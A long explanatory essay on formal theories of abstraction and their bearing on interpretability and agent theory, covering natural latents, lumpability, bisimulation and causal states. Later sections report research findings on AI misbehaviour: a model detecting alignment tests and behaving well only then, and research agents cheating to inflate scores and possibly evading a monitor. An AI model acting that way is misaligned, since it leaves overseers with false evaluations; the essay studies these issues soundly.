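# Formalising abstraction: what is known, why it is hard, and what its absence holds up in interpretability and the study of agents

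## What abstraction is, and what a theory of it would have to say

An abstraction is a description of a system that leaves out most of the detail but can still be used to answer some range of questions about it. A street map omits the trees and still shows the quickest way to the station. Temperature is an abstraction over the motion of molecules, and "the program is sorting a list" is an abstraction over the voltages in a chip. Physicists, statisticians, philosophers and computer scientists have each worked out mathematics for part of the subject, but nobody has a general procedure that takes a detailed description of a system and returns the concepts people should use to think about it. This gap has become a practical problem with neural networks, because their makers can read every number inside them but mostly lack a shorter account of what the numbers do. In *The Plan*, his research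 update for 2025, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth calls abstraction the bottleneck for interpreting such networks and for understanding agents.

A *low-level description* of a system is a detailed account of it, and a *high-level description* is a less detailed account of the same system. The terms are relative, since a description in terms of molecules is low-level compared with one in terms of temperature but high-level compared with one in terms of quarks. An *ontology* is the set of variables or concepts that a person, model or theory uses to describe the world.

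### A gas in a box

A four-litre box of air holds about 10^23 molecules. Each has three coordinates of position and three of velocity, so the low-level description takes about 6 × 10^23 numbers. The usual high-level description consists of the total energy, the volume of the box and the number of molecules. Someone predicting how the gas will behave a minute from now does as well with those three numbers as with the most careful feasible measurement of everything else.

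The forecast fails because collisions amplify small errors. If one ball strikes another slightly off the expected point, the second leaves at a slightly wrong angle, and the error has grown by the time it reaches a third. Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, estimate that each collision multiplies the uncertainty by 1 + 2l/r, where l is the average distance between collisions and r is the radius of a ball. For billiard balls of radius 2.9 centimetres that travel a metre between collisions, the factor is about 70, and an error of one nanometre outgrows the ball within five collisions. In air, on their figures, quantum uncertainty alone exceeds the radius of a nitrogen molecule by the first collision, so no instrument could make the forecast possible. They also argue that all useful probabilities have a quantum origin, a much bolder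 claim that the gas example does not need. Very small outside influences grow in the same way. Hammett, citing an exercise in Padmanabhan's textbook *Theoretical Astrophysics*, notes that the gravity of a single electron at the edge of the universe would completely change the paths of air molecules after about 60 collisions.

Uncertainty about the total energy does not grow in this way. Collisions transfer energy between molecules without changing the total, so an observer who knows it to within one per cent today will still know it to within one per cent tomorrow, provided the box is well insulated. The same is true of the number of molecules and the volume. The best forecast the observer can still make is the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, a standard probability distribution over molecular speeds, with those three quantities filled in. Wentworth stresses that this holds for a human, an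 alien or a superintelligence. All of them measure with finite precision, and the gas amplifies small errors whoever measures it.

Strictly speaking, collisions move the rest of the information rather than erase it. The classical equations of motion are reversible, so they destroy nothing. *Kinetic Theory of Dynamical Systems* notes that the volume of the region of possible states stays constant even while the region stretches exponentially in some directions. Suppose someone flips two coins in secret and reveals only that they match. The listener has learned something about the pair but nothing about either coin. Collisions similarly turn knowledge of individual positions into knowledge of how the positions relate, spread over digits far too fine for anyone to measure.

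Such losses are typical. For example, a function might have a million input bits and one output bit, with the output for each possible input chosen by a coin flip. A person who knows the whole function and all but 50 of the input bits still faces 2^50 possible inputs. Almost exactly half of these give a 1, so the person can do little better than guess the output. *Maybe insensitive functions are a natural ontology generator* concludes that nearly all functions of many inputs behave like this, and that useful concepts come from the rare quantities that can still be predicted when a little information is missing.

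The example has limits. As Merrett defines an ideal gas, its molecules collide only with the walls, so the example needs a real, dilute gas. A draught in the box also carries usable information until it dies down, so the right summary depends on how far ahead the observer wants to predict. And physics has no finished general theory to borrow, because statistical mechanics, which connects molecules to bulk behaviour, still lacks a generally accepted framework, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics* (2023).

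### The vocabulary, in coins

A *coarse-graining* is a map that sends many low-level states to one high-level state. For example, two coin flips have four possible outcomes. Counting the heads sends each outcome to 0, 1 or 2, so "heads then tails" and "tails then heads" both map to 1.

*Entropy*, written H(X), is the average uncertainty about X in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about one fair coin flip. The two coins have an entropy of 2 bits. The number of heads is 1 with probability 1/2, and 0 or 2 with probability 1/4 each, so its entropy is 1.5 bits. *Conditional entropy*, H(X|Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. A person who knows the number of heads still has, on average, 0.5 bits of uncertainty about the coins.

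The other terms need a slightly richer example. Let X and Y be two-digit records. One fair coin, S, sets the first digit of both. The second digit of X comes from a separate coin A, and the second digit of Y from another coin B. If S and B land 1 and A lands 0, then X is 10 and Y is 11.

*Mutual information*, I(X;Y), is the number of bits by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. Here H(X) is 2 bits. Y reveals the first digit of X, which is S, but not the second, so H(X|Y) is 1 bit and the mutual information is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. Two variables are *conditionally independent* given a third if, once the third is known, knowing one gives no further information about the other. X and Y are conditionally independent given S, because the only digits left unknown are A and B, which are independent of each other.

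An observer who sees only the records might posit a hidden coin to explain why the first digits always match. That coin is a *latent variable*, a part of the model that is never observed. A *Bayes net* draws such a model as a diagram, with arrows from S to X and from S to Y. The diagram stands for the equation P(S, X, Y) = P(S) · P(X|S) · P(Y|S), which gives the case above a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out in *Natural Latents* that the equation permits dependence but does not require it. For example, three unrelated coins satisfy the same diagram.

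Probabilities alone do not determine what would happen if somebody interfered. Predicting that requires a *structural causal model*, a set of variables with an equation for how each is produced from others. In the example, S is a coin flip, X is S followed by A, and Y is S followed by B. An *intervention* replaces one equation with a value set by hand. If the first digit of X is observed to be 1, the first digit of Y is certainly 1. If a person sets the first digit of X to 1, the first digit of Y is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, because S is unaffected. In a rival model, Y copies its first digit from X. This model fits every passive observation equally well, but it predicts that setting the first digit of X also sets the first digit of Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* traces the field to the biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s. Its modern form owes most to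 the computer scientist Judea Pearl and to Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines.

### Four questions that people run together

The simplest question about an abstraction is which information to keep. For the gas, this is the energy, volume and number of molecules. Information theory suits this question well because it measures how much information a summary retains about something else. Theories of dynamics also suit it well because they identify the quantities that a system preserves over time.

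How to divide the retained information into concepts is a separate question. A physicist may report energy, volume and number, or pressure, volume and temperature, since for a given gas either list can be worked out from the other. Or suppose the records share two fair coin flips, S and T. One observer reports S and T, and another reports S and whether T matches it. Both reports hold 2 bits, split evenly over two independent items, so we can't use entropy to rank them. Shani (2026), in *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts*, complains more generally that information theory largely leaves open how concepts are organised internally. Few theories address the division directly. The most developed is Sam Eisenstat's *condensation*, which organises latent variables so that each set of questions can be answered using as little stored information as possible.

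A theory of abstraction would also have to account for the laws that the concepts obey. In a dilute gas of single atoms, for example, pressure times volume equals two thirds of the energy, and a list of variables doesn't contain that equation. Wentworth acknowledges that his own work may tell a scientist which variables belong in a high-level law but not how they are related. Two kinds of theory are relevant here. One concerns when a coarse-grained state is enough to predict the next coarse-grained state. The other, *causal abstraction*, requires that intervening and then summarising give the same result as summarising and then intervening.

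Most of the interest in abstraction within AI depends on whether different observers would choose the same concepts. Answers to the other questions about abstraction could leave this one open, because a summary that is excellent for one mind and purpose may be useless for another. Theorems about translating one model's latent variables into another's are relevant here, as are comparisons between separately trained networks.

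Nobody has one theory for all four. Shani checked ten mathematical frameworks, from geometry to game theory, against thirteen things that people and machines do with concepts, such as combining them, revising them and judging their similarity. He found that none of the frameworks supports all thirteen without additions. A commenter under *The Plan* doubts that any formula for good concepts exists, any more than one for a strong economy.

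### Same predictions, different insides

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine gave the classic reason for pessimism about agreement, which is that two models can make exactly the same predictions and have entirely different internal variables. Stanford (2023), in *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, describes the challenge as having more than one account of the hidden workings behind the same well-confirmed phenomena. Philosophers usually call this *underdetermination* if there is a fact about which account is right, and *indeterminacy* if there isn't. Wentworth and Lorell use "indeterminacy" for the whole problem.

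The two-digit records are enough to produce it. Alice explains them with the single hidden coin S. Bob posits a hidden two-digit number, with X containing both digits and Y containing the first digit and a random one. Carol posits a hidden two-digit number too, but in her account Y contains both digits and X contains the first digit and a random one. All three explanations give each of the eight possible pairs of records a probability of 1/8, so no amount of data on X and Y could favour one of them. Yet Carol's hidden number cannot be recovered from Bob's, because its second digit appears only in Y. An engineer studying a neural network is better placed than someone guessing at a hidden coin because she can intervene on the internals directly, but she must still decide which combinations of a billion numbers to treat as a variable.

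The *natural abstraction hypothesis* is the opposing claim that many different minds in the same environment come to use roughly the same high-level concepts. In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, Wentworth (2021) proposes that the physical world contains subsystems for which a low-dimensional summary holds all the information relevant "far away". In the gas example, "far away" meant later in time, but here it can also mean distant in space or in a chain of influences. Wentworth adds that these summaries are the objects and categories people already recognise, and that a wide range of learning systems will find them. *The natural abstraction hypothesis*, a commentary on the idea, divides it into three sub-claims and calls the one about the physical world "abstractability". The sub-claims can fail separately. For example, the world might compress well into concepts that humans do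 not use.

A commenter on Wentworth's post distinguished a "useful" abstraction hypothesis from a "unique" one, because low-dimensional summaries may work well even if there is more than one good set of them. Another gave the example of traditional Polynesian navigators, who track an imagined reference island against the stars and find Western bird's-eye charts as baffling as Western anthropologists found their method. Wentworth replied that minds need not all hold the same concepts (a tribe on a tropical island may have no notion of snow), but that natural concepts are roughly discrete, with no near-duplicates that could be mistaken for them. This discreteness would explain how people learn a new word from so few examples. Wentworth's claim is weaker and easier to believe than the claim that every mind will divide the world the same way.

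### What would count as evidence

Wentworth and Lorell assume two agents who make the same predictions about two observables, each with latent variables that account for all the dependence between those observables. They prove that one agent can then guarantee that her latent is a function of the other's only if hers is what they call a natural latent. The proof does not establish whether a given brain or network meets these assumptions, and Wentworth and Lorell note that many distributions have no natural latent.

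Researchers can test a method for finding high-level variables on a small network that they have built or trained to carry out a known algorithm, by checking whether the method recovers that algorithm. Failure is strong evidence against the method, but success is weaker evidence for it, because a network made for the purpose may be tidier than one trained on large amounts of internet data.

The large models people care about have no known correct answers to check results against, so researchers tend to rely on agreement between methods, which can mislead. Shani had nine procedures sort everyday items into categories and compared the results with human judgments. Four of them put "crowbar" among the birds. All four used the same numerical representation of words, in which "crowbar" is near the same words as "crow", so their agreement was one piece of evidence, not four.

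The rest is argument from physics, from how children learn words, and from what engineers have needed in other fields. Such arguments can make a hypothesis worth testing and show which assumption two people disagree about, but they cannot establish how large an effect is or whether a particular network has the structure in question.

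## The argument that a missing theory of abstraction holds up other work

Wentworth argues that abstraction is a bottleneck in *The Plan*, a series of posts he has published every year since 2021 on how he hopes to achieve AI alignment, meaning AI systems that reliably pursue what people want. He doesn't expect events to follow any one plan, so he looks for a *robust bottleneck*, a subproblem that blocks many different plans. His example is an engineer who wants to build a solid-state amplifier in 1940. She can't know which material or design will succeed, but for almost any design she will need fast prototypes and a way to see the fields and charges inside them. Wentworth reasons that a subproblem that blocks many of the plans people have thought of is more likely to block the ones they haven't, including whichever one people end up following.

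His argument that abstraction is such a subproblem has six steps:

1. Effort does the most good on a robust bottleneck.
2. A promising way to align an AI is to redirect its internal search towards a target that people choose, which requires finding that target among the AI's own concepts.
3. Researchers look for those concepts in units that are easy to measure, such as single neurons. These units respond to several unrelated things, so they are the wrong units.
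4. Finding the right units requires a theory of which patterns in the world a trained system will represent, and in what form.
5. People who want to define agents and their goals mathematically need the same theory.
6. Trial and error cannot replace the theory, because it repairs only the problems that people notice. Delegating the work to AI cannot replace it either, because people must understand a problem well enough to judge the answer.

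The rule about bottlenecks is sensible, but the result depends on which plans are counted. In the 2025 update, Wentworth restricts the claim to plans that are not doomed for other reasons. He grants that abstraction does not seem to block half a dozen popular approaches, but he expects all of them to fail anyway. A reader who thinks one of them could work, such as training on human feedback and fixing problems as they appear, will count different plans and may find a different bottleneck. Much of the argument therefore depends on his case against these approaches.

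### Redirecting a search

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth set out his preferred use of interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks. The strategy is called *retargeting the search*. A capable AI might contain a general search process that accepts a goal and looks for ways to achieve it, much as a route planner accepts any destination. Engineers would find the AI's internal concept for what they want it to pursue, such as "what the user intends", then find the search process and make that concept its goal. The strategy assumes that the network contains such a process and that its concepts roughly match human ones.

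Wentworth lists several weaknesses in his own method. Somebody still has to choose the target, and Wentworth would not try the method on a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be fatal. He also expects that engineers would have to build the target from the AI's concepts instead of finding it ready-made, and would have to repeat the procedure during training.

A commenter on the post doubts that a powerful search process can be given new goals. The chess program Stockfish searches quickly because it has specialised shortcuts for judging which moves lead to a win. Making it hold as many pawns as possible at some point in the game would mean discarding those shortcuts. Wentworth answers a similar objection by arguing that many shortcuts depend on the environment and not on the goal. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance ignores the walls but is a useful guide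 between any two points. Neither example is a large trained network, so the examples don't settle what training produces.

A more direct objection to the bottleneck claim is that some safety methods don't have to wait for a better theory of abstraction, though it would help them. In debate, a proposed method in which AI systems argue against each other, even a crude tool that shows which neurons are active gives a debater some evidence. A tool that crude is no use for retargeting, which does have to wait for a better theory.

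Even if the theory showed which concepts a network contains, the desired one might be fuzzy or missing. *The pointer resolution problem* argues that an AI's concepts for what people care about could exist but be very fuzzy. A commenter under the 2025 update suggests that concepts such as love and humour depend on how human minds are built, so they may not be natural for an AI with a different design.

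### Units that are easy to measure

Wentworth illustrates the problem with existing tools by imagining an engineer who tries to retarget a network with something like ROME, a technique for editing what a language model has learned. The engineer looks for low-rank components of the network's matrices, which act along only a few directions, and adjusts those that seem to match a concept. Wentworth expects this to work unreliably because the components turn out to be *polysemantic*, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things. An edit aimed at one concept can therefore disturb others.

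He thinks polysemanticity appears when researchers have picked the wrong units. In his view, people treat neurons, low-rank components and directions in activation space as units of meaning mainly because they are simple to measure. His slogan is "We Don't Get To Choose The Ontology". He compares the mistake to modelling a network as a decision tree, a branching series of simple questions. The modeller needs an enormous tree and concludes that the network is hopelessly complicated, when the problem is the choice of a tree.

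The rival explanation is that no clean units exist. Wentworth used to believe something close to this, and he credits Uri Alon's systems biology textbook with helping to change his mind. Mutations can connect almost any gene regulator to any other, yet real regulatory networks look nothing like random ones and contain a lot of structure that people can understand.

He also argues that units of meaning need only be approximately clean. Suppose people want to maximise U but instead maximise a stand-in V that is within ε of U everywhere. Let v be the best option according to V and u the best according to U. Then U(v) ≥ V(v) − ε ≥ V(u) − ε ≥ U(u) − 2ε, so choosing v instead of u lowers U by at most 2ε. The danger comes from options for which V stops tracking U altogether, as when planners judged a Soviet nail factory by the number of nails and got useless tacks. Similarly, a slightly impure unit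 of meaning is harmless if it stays only slightly impure in situations that nobody has tested.

Some definitions do work in every case, and mutual information is one. Suppose a secret signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a device leaks its square. The correlation between signal and leak is zero, but an eavesdropper still learns whether the signal was 0, which is about 0.92 bits of information. If an engineer reduced the mutual information to zero, the eavesdropper could learn nothing about the signal from the leak. Wentworth wants definitions of concepts that are as reliable as this.

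These arguments show that clean concepts are possible, but not that a given network uses them. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team interprets the record differently. It thinks networks contain some legible structure, which drives the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also affect performance. If so, better units would not remove that tail. Polysemantic neurons are consistent with both accounts, so they don't favour either. Sparse autoencoders, which learn their units from a network's activations, are the best-known attempt to find better units, and their results are mixed.

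### The theorem he hopes for

Wentworth's proposed solution is a "grand theorem", which would state that certain kinds of structure inside a trained or evolved system tend to correspond to natural abstractions in its environment. For example, some structure in a person's brain and some structure in a network would both correspond to the pattern that dogs make in the world. An engineer could then translate between the person's concept and the network's, because both would have a known relation to that pattern.

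The theorem would also let researchers build a measuring instrument, which Wentworth calls a *pragmascope*. They would train a network on some environment, extract the structures that the theorem identifies, and translate them into a form people can read. This would measure which parts of the environment count as "things" for a wide range of minds.

Nobody has proved such a theorem. In the 2025 update, Wentworth reports partial results about the environment but calls the question of how networks represent it wide open. He expects that answering it will require singular learning theory, which relates what a network learns to the geometry of its error surface. A commenter objects that the basic version of this theory describes a learner that tries every possible setting of the network, whereas real training moves only between neighbouring settings, so an excellent solution can be practically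 out of reach. This gap is serious because the theorem has to be about the networks that training actually produces.

The existing theory has not yet helped anyone build anything either. In late 2023 and early 2024, Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell spent three to four months on an image editor meant to make edits, such as moving one person's head, by altering natural latents inside an image-generating network. By Wentworth's account, the editor did not work very well, and the project taught them little and was "a pretty major mistake". They had deliberately tried the crudest version at each step, so the failure is weak evidence against the theory, but the theory's practical value is still undemonstrated.

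### The route through agents

Wentworth identifies the same gap in the mathematical study of agents. He wants a function that takes a low-level physics simulation and locates anything in it that copies itself, as a bacterium does. No copy is perfect atom by atom, so the function needs a criterion for when one thing is a copy of another, and Wentworth guesses that finding this criterion is about 80 per cent of the problem. He sees a similar need in specifying what a person's goals refer to, and in keeping an agent's goal intact when its picture of the world changes. These problems involve abstraction, but biologists study bacteria successfully without a formal definition of a copy. The missing theory holds up work on a general mathematics of agents, and its importance for AI safety depends on whether safety requires such a mathematics.

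### Does engineering need the theory first?

Wentworth points out that civil and electrical engineers often get a new bridge or circuit right on the first attempt, because they can test the parts separately and calculate how the parts will behave together. Someone in 1600 who wanted a mile-high tower would have done better to study materials and structures than to build a series of taller towers. He concedes that software is a partial exception and thinks AI resembles software. Steam engines are another exception, since engineers ran them for about a century before Sadi Carnot laid the foundations of thermodynamics.

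His other reason is that people who don't understand a system often measure something other than what they think they are measuring, so their trial and error improves the wrong thing.

By contrast, Google DeepMind's interpretability team no longer aims to reverse-engineer networks completely. Disappointed with progress, it adopted what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Its researchers now choose a goal that matters for safety and then a *proxy task*, a test on today's models that tracks progress towards the goal. They try the simplest methods first. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, believes the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead, according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him.

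*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* takes its main example from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to zero, because the model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. To weaken the model's awareness of being tested, researchers took the difference in activations between two contrasting prompts and subtracted this "steering vector" from the model's activations. Misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. Sparse autoencoders, despite years of work on them, did no better than this one vector. The paper concludes that "partial understanding sufficed".

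This counts against Wentworth, because an easily measured direction fixed an important test. But the original score of zero is also a good example of his worry about measurement. The DeepMind team acknowledges that the vector might contain something related to misalignment, so that subtracting it caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it, though they doubt this happened. Ruling it out means finding out what the direction represents, which is the question Wentworth wants a theory to answer, although further experiments could also reduce the doubt.

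The team treats full reverse-engineering as one bet among several and argues only that the next researcher to join the field would do more good on practical work. It also warns that a proxy can mislead. For example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions would pass a benchmark built from them but miss strategic deception. One commenter replied that Newton and Darwin could not have named the uses of their theories in advance, so requiring a practical goal would have stopped their work. Another commenter answered that the vast majority of progress is incremental.

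### Ten failures repaired without the theory

The strongest evidence so far for the practical approach comes from an experiment in which AI agents did the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known failures to repair in small models of roughly two to seven billion parameters. The failures included deception, compliance with jailbreaks, and sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's mistaken belief.

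Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier methods, proposed its own, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and received scores on three to five benchmarks. It could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and the experimenters rejected any method that clearly damaged general ability. They measured success as the share of the possible improvement achieved, (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline), so a rise from 0.4 to 0.7 counted as half. They combined the benchmark results with a geometric mean, so a method that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero.

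Across the ten failures, the best methods closed between 26 per cent (for sycophancy) and 96 per cent (for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a stand-in for the real goal) of the gap. The top method for each failure also improved scores on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Selected methods kept their benefit on models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly all did well in Petri, an automated audit that tests a model through extended conversations.

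In a harder trial, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. Training on about 2,400 examples closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. The 65 per cent figure is less independent than it looks, because Sonnet 5 was optimising against the same kind of audit that produced it.

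The comparison with people is weaker. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers submitted one version and could not revise it, while each agent team chose its best result from roughly 150 attempts. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the deception gap and humans closed 20 per cent, but the best human ideas in the full paper closed more than half of it.

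All of this work proceeded without a theory of abstraction. For jailbreaks, the agents' methods even included editing a "refusal direction", an activation direction of the kind Wentworth distrusts. The missing theory therefore does not hold up the repair of failures that people can already test for, and his claim should be narrowed to exclude them.

He can reasonably reply that ordinary trial and error will solve such failures anyway, so the remaining danger lies in problems that nobody notices. The experiment provides little evidence about such problems. Chen and colleagues note that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark, and that they did not check whether the repairs survive extensive further training. They also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method in the hope of a lucky score, and they warn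 that an agent that tried harder to cheat might evade their monitor.

### Delegating what one does not understand

Even if AI agents can do alignment research, Wentworth thinks people who delegate it to them, including work on the theory of abstraction, will struggle to tell real progress from plausible rubbish. He compares these people to the client in a comedy sketch who asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some transparent. A better expert would not help much, because the client doesn't understand what he is asking for.

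Bowkis and colleagues independently support this argument in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They argue that research without a clear test of success will contain systematic errors that nobody detects. Training pressure makes this worse because the mistakes that remain are the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. Agents that share weights and data may also make the same mistakes.

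*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, offers a rival account of the bottleneck, in which the field has more promising directions than people to pursue them. If so, cheap automated labour would help immediately. In a relevant test, Chen and colleagues gave 30 runs a human idea to start from and let 30 others choose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well, but people had already chosen the failures and the benchmarks for both, using much of the client's understanding to do so. Someone who asks agents to find the correct units of meaning in a large network has no comparable benchmark to give them.

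*Can we safely automate alignment research* suggests approaching such questions in stages. Automated researchers would first do empirical work on methods for checking research, and people would then use the improved methods on harder problems. This is a serious alternative to understanding everything first, if people can test the checking methods on cases with known answers.

There is time for a long search for a theorem if powerful AI is ten years away, but if it is three years away, there is a stronger reason to start with the failures that agents can already repair. Wentworth wrote in 2023 that he would change strategy substantially only if he thought powerful AI was about 18 to 24 months away. At the end of 2024, he guessed that it was about ten years away, but said that new reasoning models might cut this to two or three, in which case any good outcome would probably require delegating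 much of the research to AI. The DeepMind team gives particular weight to work that would be useful within two to five years.

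## Theory: which details can be dropped once the goal is fixed

Three numbers are enough to describe the gas in the box because the observer wants to predict only its bulk behaviour, not where each molecule goes. Once a goal like this is fixed, mathematicians can often prove which details are irrelevant and derive the smallest description that still serves the goal. Their best results concern prediction, where the *target* is whatever the description has to predict, such as the system's own future or the reward an agent will receive.

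### Merging the states of a chain

A *Markov chain* is a system that moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. Suppose a chain has states a, b and c, and moves between them with these probabilities:

| From | To a | To b | To c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.3 |
| b | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 |
| c | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An observer wants to treat a and b as one state, M. The two states behave differently in other respects, but both move to c with probability 0.3. If she knows only that the chain is in M, she can predict that it will move to c at the next step with probability 0.3, and learning whether it is in a or b would not improve her forecast. The merged system is still a Markov chain, with states M and c.

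Now suppose b moves to c or a with probability 0.5 each. The chain always enters M at a, so its probability of moving to c next is 0.3 just after it arrives. If it is still in M one step later, it is equally likely to be in a or b, and the probability is 0.4. If it stays in M for another step, the probability is about 0.36. The probability now depends on how long the chain has been in M, so no single number can describe the move from M to c.

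John Kemeny and Laurie Snell proved the general condition for merging the states of a Markov chain into groups, which *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) restates. The merged process is a Markov chain with the same transition probabilities for every starting distribution exactly when all the states in any one group have the same total probability of moving into any other given group. This property is called *strong lumpability*. Kemeny and Snell's own example is the weather in the Land of Oz, where rain and snow merge into "bad weather". *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) explains that if the condition fails, the merged process depends on its history for at least some starting distributions.

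A proposed grouping is easy to check, but a good one is hard to find because there are so many candidates. Ten states can be grouped in 115,975 ways, and twenty in more than 50 trillion. Nilsson Jacobi and Görnerup (2007), in *A dual eigenvector condition for strong lumpability of Markov chains*, point out that this makes the condition useless for finding groups even in moderately sized chains. They instead search for eigenvectors of the transition matrix that have equal entries for all the states in a group. They also note that a chain can have several valid groupings. Other chains have only the trivial ones, which merge all the states or none of them (*Higher-Order Kullback-Leibler Aggregation of Markov Chains*, 2016).

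### Adding actions and rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. Researchers usually model its environment as a *Markov decision process*, a Markov chain whose transition probabilities depend on the agent's action and whose steps carry rewards. Robert Givan, Thomas Dean and Matthew Greig applied *bisimulation*, an idea from the study of concurrent programs, to these processes. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and has the same probability of leading into each group of bisimilar states. This definition applies the lumpability condition to each action separately and also requires equal rewards.

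The definition gives a procedure for finding the groups, even though it sounds circular. The procedure first groups states that give the same reward for each action. If an action gives two states in a group different probabilities of moving into some other group, the procedure separates them. It repeats this until no group needs splitting. An agent can then plan with one state per group without losing any reward. The procedure needs the rewards, because without them it would start with every state in one group and stop immediately.

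A summary can be smaller when it has to preserve less. For example, suppose a delivery robot should turn left at each of two junctions, but one turn leads to a £10 delivery and the other to a £4 delivery. The robot can treat the junctions as the same if it only needs to know which way to turn, but not if it also has to decide which junction to drive to. Researchers have defined many versions of state abstraction that preserve different things, and *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) compares them.

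Ravindran (2004), in *An Algebraic Approach to Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, built a framework on structure-preserving maps between decision processes. These maps can match actions as well as states, so two mirror-image rooms can count as one if turning left in the first corresponds to turning right in the second.

States in real environments are rarely exactly equivalent, so *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) studies groups of states that are only nearly alike. If state a moves to state c with probability 0.30 and state b moves to c with probability 0.31, a merged model that uses 0.305 is off by 0.005 for the next step from either state, although such errors can build up over a long plan. The section on agents covers separate work on how much of its environment an agent must model to pursue its goals at all.

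### Remembering only what predicts

An observer who sees a system's stream of outputs but not its state has to decide which parts of the past to remember. The physicist James Crutchfield and his colleagues have studied this problem since 1989 under the name *computational mechanics*. They put two histories in the same *causal state* if they give the same probabilities for every possible future.

For example, suppose a process emits 0s and 1s. After a 0, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and after a 1 it is always 0. However long the history is, only its last symbol affects the probabilities of future symbols. The process therefore has two causal states, one for histories that end in 0 and one for histories that end in 1.

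The process moves from "last symbol 0" to "last symbol 1" half the time, and always moves straight back. In the long run it spends 2/3 of its time in "last symbol 0" and 1/3 in "last symbol 1". To keep track of the causal state, an observer needs

−(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3) ≈ 0.918 bits

of memory, a quantity called the *statistical complexity*. The next symbol is uncertain by 1 bit after a 0 and by nothing after a 1, so the process produces on average 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 = 2/3 bit of new information per symbol. For a process like this one, the information that the past gives about the future is the difference between the two numbers, about 0.25 bits.

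Shalizi and Moore's *What Is a Macrostate?* reviews a theorem that any other way of grouping histories that predicts the future equally well only subdivides the causal states, except in cases of probability zero. Any such grouping therefore needs at least as much memory. The causal states also form a Markov chain, even if the outputs don't. When the goal is predicting the future, there is thus a single best choice of which information to keep, and researchers can estimate it given enough data. Researchers have also found closely related structures, called belief states, inside trained transformers, as the section on controlled experiments describes.

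Shalizi and Moore use the theory to settle an old argument about *macrostates*, the bulk descriptions used in thermodynamics. One school holds that entropy only measures an observer's ignorance. Shalizi and Moore object that this would make an observer's growing ignorance the cause of an ice cube melting. But macrostates can't be wholly objective either, because physicists successfully describe the same fluid at several levels, from its overall temperature down to the density and flow at each point.

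Their answer is that the observer chooses what to measure, and the system determines which other variables the description needs. If the current values of the measured variables predict their future values as well as their whole history does, the observer needs no others. The pressure, volume and temperature of a gas near equilibrium meet this test. If the measured variables fail it, the observer refines the description by adding variables until it passes. For any starting set of measurements, there is a unique coarsest description at which this process ends.

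A poor choice of measurements can make a simple system look very complicated. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) gives a three-state example, to which I have added illustrative numbers. From x or y, the system moves to x with probability 1/2, to y with probability 1/4 and to z with probability 1/4. From z, it moves to x with probability 1/4 and otherwise stays. An observer who sees everything needs only two causal states, because x and y give the same probabilities for what happens next. Suppose another observer can tell only whether the system is in x. When she first sees that it has left x, the probability that it returns at the next step is 0.375. If it stays away, this falls to 0.3, then to about 0.27, and keeps falling towards 0.25 without reaching it. She therefore needs infinitely many causal states, because she cannot tell y from z.

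### Levels that run by themselves

Rosas and colleagues build on this work to define when a high-level description is self-contained. Their model is software. When a computer runs the command c = a + b, the new value of c depends on a and b but not on the electrons in the transistors. They define three ways in which a level can be closed off from the detail below it:

- *Informational closure* means that the level's own past predicts its future as well as the complete low-level past does.
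- *Causal closure* means that the distinctions in the low-level past that affect the level's future match one-to-one with distinctions visible in the level's own past.
- *Computational closure* means that the level's causal states are a coarse-graining of the causal states of the low-level system.

A standard model of diffusion has all three properties. A box has two connected chambers and holds 40 molecules. At each step, the model picks one molecule at random and moves it to the other chamber with probability q. The low-level description lists each molecule's chamber and has about a trillion possible values. The high-level description is the number of molecules on the left, which has 41 possible values. If there are 30 on the left, the number falls by one with probability 0.75q and rises by one with probability 0.25q, whichever 30 they are. Someone who wants to control the future number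 can set the present number and pick at random which molecules go on the left.

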